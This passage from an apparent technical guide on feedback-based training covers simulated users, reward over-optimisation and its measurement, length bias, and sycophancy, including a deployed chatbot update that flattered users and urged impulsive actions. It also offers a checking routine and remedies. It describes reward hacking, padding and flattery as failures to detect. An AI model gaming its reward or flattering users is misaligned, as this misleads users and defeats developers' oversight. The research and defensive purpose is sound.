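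To test the tutors on real lessons, the researchers cut off human tutoring dialogues in the middle and had each model write the next turn. A separate reward model compared that turn with the one the human teacher had written. The table gives the share of comparisons each tutor won, before and after training.

| Tutor | MathDial | Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30% → 78% | 39% → 72% |
| 9B | 38% → 82% | 57% → 78% |
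| 14B | 70% → 71% | 66% → 67% |
| 27B | 82% → 89% | 84% → 82% |

The gains are largest for the two smallest models, but part of them may have little to do with teaching, because before training the student received an empty message in 70% of the 4B model's turns in the simulated lessons. The 27B model's results are more informative because it was already competent, but they are mixed.

These comparisons cover one turn at a time. In complete lessons with a different simulated student, the 27B tutor's score for supporting the student's own work rose from 0.60 to 0.96, and its score for rigour rose from 0.31 to 0.44. These gains make it less likely that the tutor had merely adapted to one student model, but nobody tested whether human students learned more.

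EDUARDO also shows how training can miss benefits that appear after an episode ends. Guiding questions rose from 23% to 41% of the 27B tutor's moves, and requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22%. Both can help the student within a lesson. Requests for the student to work independently fell to zero. Such requests may be excellent teaching, but their benefit comes in later problems, after the reward has been calculated. The same would apply to a chatbot whose advice is useful a week later.

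### How realistic are simulated users?

REFUEL's simulated user and MTPO's student were ordinary language models prompted to play a part. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) found in *DIAL* that such simulated users are too cooperative. Real users of Ash, the mental health chatbot they studied, sometimes resist its suggestions or disengage. Prompted models seldom did, so Ash made fewer mistakes with them than with real people. A policy trained with simulated users like these would get little practice with difficult conversations.

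The remedy starts with SFT on up to 160,000 real sessions. A second model, the discriminator, then learns to tell simulated sessions from real ones and updates its probability that a session is real after each user message. Each message's reward is the resulting change in the log-odds. If the probability falls from 50% to 40% and then to 10%, the two messages get rewards of −0.41 and −1.79, so the second made the session look much less real than the first did. The message rewards add up to the overall change in log-odds for the session. The program writes eight alternatives to each of the two worst messages in a session and trains the simulator with DPO on the best and worst versions. These are valid DPO pairs because the alternatives share the same history.

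To see whether this made the simulator more useful, Zhu and colleagues compared how often each of 14 chatbots made mistakes with real and simulated users. The last column shows how often people could pick out the real session from a pair.

| Simulated user | Correlation with real mistake rates | Real session identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.48 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.63 | – |
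| Llama-3.3-70B after SFT | 0.53 | 67% |
| After two rounds of DIAL | 0.82 | 56% |
| After three rounds of DIAL | 0.78 | 55% |

SFT brought the overall mistake rate close to the real one, but it was no better than prompting at predicting which chatbots would make more mistakes. DIAL was better at this, though with 14 chatbots the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94. The people who tried to identify real sessions were team members who already knew the simulators' habits, which makes the 55% result more impressive.

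A more realistic simulated user can lower a chatbot's measured success rate. On MultiWOZ, a public dataset of booking and travel conversations, a prompted simulator reported success 99% of the time, compared with 93% for a simulator after three rounds of DIAL. The evaluation program counted a task as complete when the simulator reported that it was, without checking the answers against the database, so the lower figure may be more accurate.

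Zhu and colleagues haven't yet used DIAL to train a chatbot, so it isn't known whether a better simulator produces a better policy. Before training, a developer with several chatbots in use can at least repeat their test by checking whether the simulator ranks those chatbots in the same order as real users do.

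## Checking whether the model exploits flaws in the feedback

Reward models, AI judges and simulated users are imperfect stand-ins for real people. Training against a stand-in usually improves replies at first. Later, it may lead to over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to produce whatever the stand-in overrates, so the measured reward keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, falls.

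### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, which avoided the cost of collecting many human labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's replies with both models. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

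Let d be the square root of KL(policy ‖ reference). Under reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The starting policy scores zero, and the peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is about 20. At a KL divergence of 100 it is down to 0.39, and at 148 the whole improvement has gone. Whatever the constants, the formula puts this last point at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

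Not every flawed reward produces this shape. For example, an error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes cases where true quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, so developers need to plot the curve for each new combination of model and reward.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a second judge to check for this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to 1,000 prompts from a different dataset. Claude was the stronger judge but cost 20 times as much, too much to grade every training sample. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and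 then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%.

The size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of exploitation, because one judge may be stricter. The warning sign is one judge's scores rising while the other's fall, which a constant difference in strictness can't cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the second judge's errors could also change as the policy changes, so they examined the criteria that only the training judge marked as met. These suggested that the policy was giving template-like answers.

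Plotting results against KL divergence is useful within one method but a poor way to compare methods. Picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL divergence of only about 6, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence for the same improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be much too high or too low for another.

### How exposed each method is

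Of the three methods, RLHF carries the highest risk of exploiting flaws in the feedback, because the policy keeps generating new replies during training. If the reward model overrates one of them, the next update makes similar replies more likely. The reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. When Tang and colleagues trained online, their preference model became less accurate on the policy's new pairs of replies during the run.

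Offline RWR can only reweight replies that are already in its data. If a developer samples four replies to each prompt and makes their weights add up to 1, no reply can get more than four times its equal share, so the ideal target makes no reply more than four times as likely as it was under the reference model. Five rounds with fresh samples raise this limit to 4⁵, or 1,024 times. Repeated RWR can therefore exploit a reward model much as RLHF does, and even a single round amplifies any flaw that gives high scores to bad replies in the data.

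The experiments closest to RWR use simpler forms of selection. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling, which resembles exponential weighting with a small β. They found that the gold score followed d × (a − b d), which also rises and then falls. Tang and colleagues ran SFT on the better of two replies. Online training usually gave a better trade-off between quality and KL than offline training, but on general chat offline training did as well or slightly better. Neither experiment used graded weights, so they are only indirect evidence about RWR.

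DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. Runs with a loose KL limit did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as they drifted further. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO.

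The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. The cause is probably different, though, because the DPO loss hardly constrains replies outside its training pairs. As in the experiments described earlier, accuracy at ranking pairs was a poor guide to quality. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no correlation between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC.

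### Longer replies

A longer reply can cover more of the points a rater is looking for, and it can look like more work went into it. If raters choose longer replies more often, a reward model learns that length predicts preference. The policy can then earn reward by adding unhelpful text. A model trained with DPO can learn to do the same directly from the preference pairs.

Keeping the policy close to the reference model doesn't necessarily prevent it from exploiting flaws in the feedback. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained more of the variation in DPO's implicit rewards in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features such as length.

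Length-controlled scoring estimates how often a model would win if its replies were as long as its opponent's. The evaluator fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as an input, then sets that difference to zero. Suppose the fitted log-odds of winning are 0.1 + 0.3 × L, where L is the extra length in hundreds of tokens. A model whose replies are 100 tokens longer wins 60% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 52%. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of this method that also adjusts for the difficulty of each prompt. The correction applies equally to padding and useful detail, so it may undervalue a model whose extra detail is useful.

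Penalising length during training is riskier than correcting for it in a test. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. Strengthening the penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who ran only a multiple-choice test would have missed the damage.

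Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. One likely reason is that caveats add length, so a model penalised for length drops them. Lamparth and colleagues also linked flattery to shorter replies. In 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although it had no statistically significant effect on flattery in their GRPO runs.

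Rafailov and colleagues found that adding a length correction to DPO changed the relationship between KL and win rate but didn't stop over-optimisation. At low KL, the corrected version did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Flattery and user approval

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or praise them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

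The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI published no experiment that separated these effects, so the thumbs-up data is a likely contributor but has not been shown to be the only cause.

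A small change in the mix of rewards can be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than an honest correction. Suppose the correction scores 0.4 higher on the main reward, while the flattering reply scores 1 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, the correction leads by 0.12. At 70% and 30%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02.

OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so it partly measured what training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

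*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimisation makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. For the ideal target that RLHF and exponentially weighted regression share, this happens exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. A few very high scores can therefore increase agreement even if agreeing replies have a lower average reward than correcting ones.

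Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time. Corrections always score 0.5. Of the agreeing replies, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 2, so they average 0.2. At β = 2, the optimal policy agrees 28% of the time, slightly less often than the reference model. At β = 0.5 it agrees 50% of the time, and at β = 0.25 it agrees 95% of the time. Passing a flattery test at a high β therefore doesn't show that a model trained at a lower β would pass.

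Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to keep them from becoming more common. In this example, the penalty at β = 0.5 would be about 0.43. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to recognise false beliefs, because otherwise the model would also learn not to agree with users who are right.

Researchers still disagree about how much flattery comes from preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's views, and adds that checking whether raters agree with one another won't remove a bias they all share. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) objects that many papers name preference training as the main cause without testing the claim. Flattery can also grow without any reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them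 less reliable* (2025), training for a warm tone increased errors, and the odds of a wrong answer rose by about another 25% when the user had stated a belief. A developer should therefore test for flattery even if the training data contain no user ratings.

### Giving away the answer in tutoring

A reward can also fail because it doesn't measure something that matters. When Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter EDUARDO tutor without the fixed penalty for factual errors and for giving away the solution, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the penalty. The student's measured improvement hardly changed, at 0.23 without the penalty and 0.25 with it.

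Because the student was tested on a different problem without the tutor's words, giving away the answer earned no extra reward. But it wasn't penalised either, so training did not discourage it. A measure outside the reward did show a difference. On MathDial, a separate model preferred the tutor's turns to a human teacher's 65% of the time, down from 78%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop in teaching quality is large.

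Earlier tutoring systems gave the tutor an even stronger incentive to reveal the answer, because they tested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still visible. For any long conversation, it helps to count the behaviours that matter as well as measure the final outcome.

### A checking routine

Over-optimisation is much easier to detect if the checks are ready before training starts. A practical routine is:

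1. **Set aside prompts that training won't use.** Include ordinary requests, factual questions with known answers, and conversations in which the user is wrong. For multi-turn training, include whole conversations with a simulated user that training didn't use.
2. **Choose a second judge.** It should come from a different model family and shouldn't have learned from the same labels as the reward model. Have people rate a sample of replies too, since both judges may like the same bad habits.
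3. **Sample replies at regular intervals.** Check every 20 to 50 updates in RLHF, after each round of RWR, and at least four times during the first pass of DPO.
4. **Log the same measurements each time.** Record the training reward (or DPO's implicit rewards), KL divergence, length, factual accuracy, stated confidence and the rate of flattery. For DPO, also record the log-probability of the chosen replies to detect likelihood displacement.
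5. **Compare each checkpoint with the starting model.** Show the second judge both replies in both orders, and calculate the win rate with and without a correction for length.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a test for sycophancy. The model is given stories from people asking whether they were in the wrong, both with and without the user's opinion. It counts as sycophantic on a story if at least four of five replies switch to the user's view. In one story, someone had left no tip when collecting a takeaway. The model said this was not wrong in 14 of 15 trials without the user's opinion, but when the user said it was wrong, the model agreed in four of five trials.

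Training should stop if the second judge's score falls at two checks in a row while the training reward rises, provided the fall is larger than chance would explain. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 60%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 3-point dip could easily be chance. With 2,000 prompts, it is about 1.5 points. Using the same prompts each time usually makes the comparison more precise. After stopping, the developer can return to the best checkpoint and confirm its score on new prompts.

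Training should stop if flattery or factual errors clearly increase, even if both judges still prefer the new replies. It should also stop if testers repeatedly complain that something feels wrong, at least until someone has investigated their complaints.

### How much the remedies help

Early stopping takes few resources and has some of the clearest evidence. The medical and science experiments by Yang and colleagues let us compare it with their own remedy, which randomly leaves out some of the grading criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. The scores are from the second judge.

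| Subject | Criteria left out | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Late in the science run, leaving out criteria gained 7 points, but stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have gained 17. The two remedies can be combined, and leaving out criteria reduces the loss from stopping too late.

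A stronger KL penalty may do little more than early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty is still useful to a developer who can't check the model often, because it limits how much worse the model can get between checks.

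Fresh labels deal with the cause more directly, because they train the reward model on people's judgements of the policy's current replies. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. Gao and colleagues found that reward models needed at least 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, and that adding more comparisons beyond that reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once.

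If new labels are too expensive, reweighting the old ones can recover some of the benefit. When Ackermann and colleagues retrained their reward model this way, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. On a chatbot dataset, the gains were only 3 or 4 points. The method also updates the reference model at each stage. In a separate test on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so the update accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Tuning β for ordinary PPO helped but didn't match the full method.

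A reward ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose three models give one reply 2.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and another 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. The first reply has the higher average, but the second wins if the developer uses the lowest score, which guards against one model overrating a reply. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites work that averaged the models' parameters instead and reduced exploitation on held-out tests. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others, which found that ensembles reduce exploitation without eliminating it. If every model learned from raters who liked long or flattering replies, the models will all make the same mistake.

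Too much caution can also reduce performance. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method that prepares for the worst plausible reward had a lower peak gold score than ordinary PPO. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both limiting the policy's drift and improving the reward, because slower optimisation doesn't correct an unreliable reward, and even a better reward can fail under enough optimisation.
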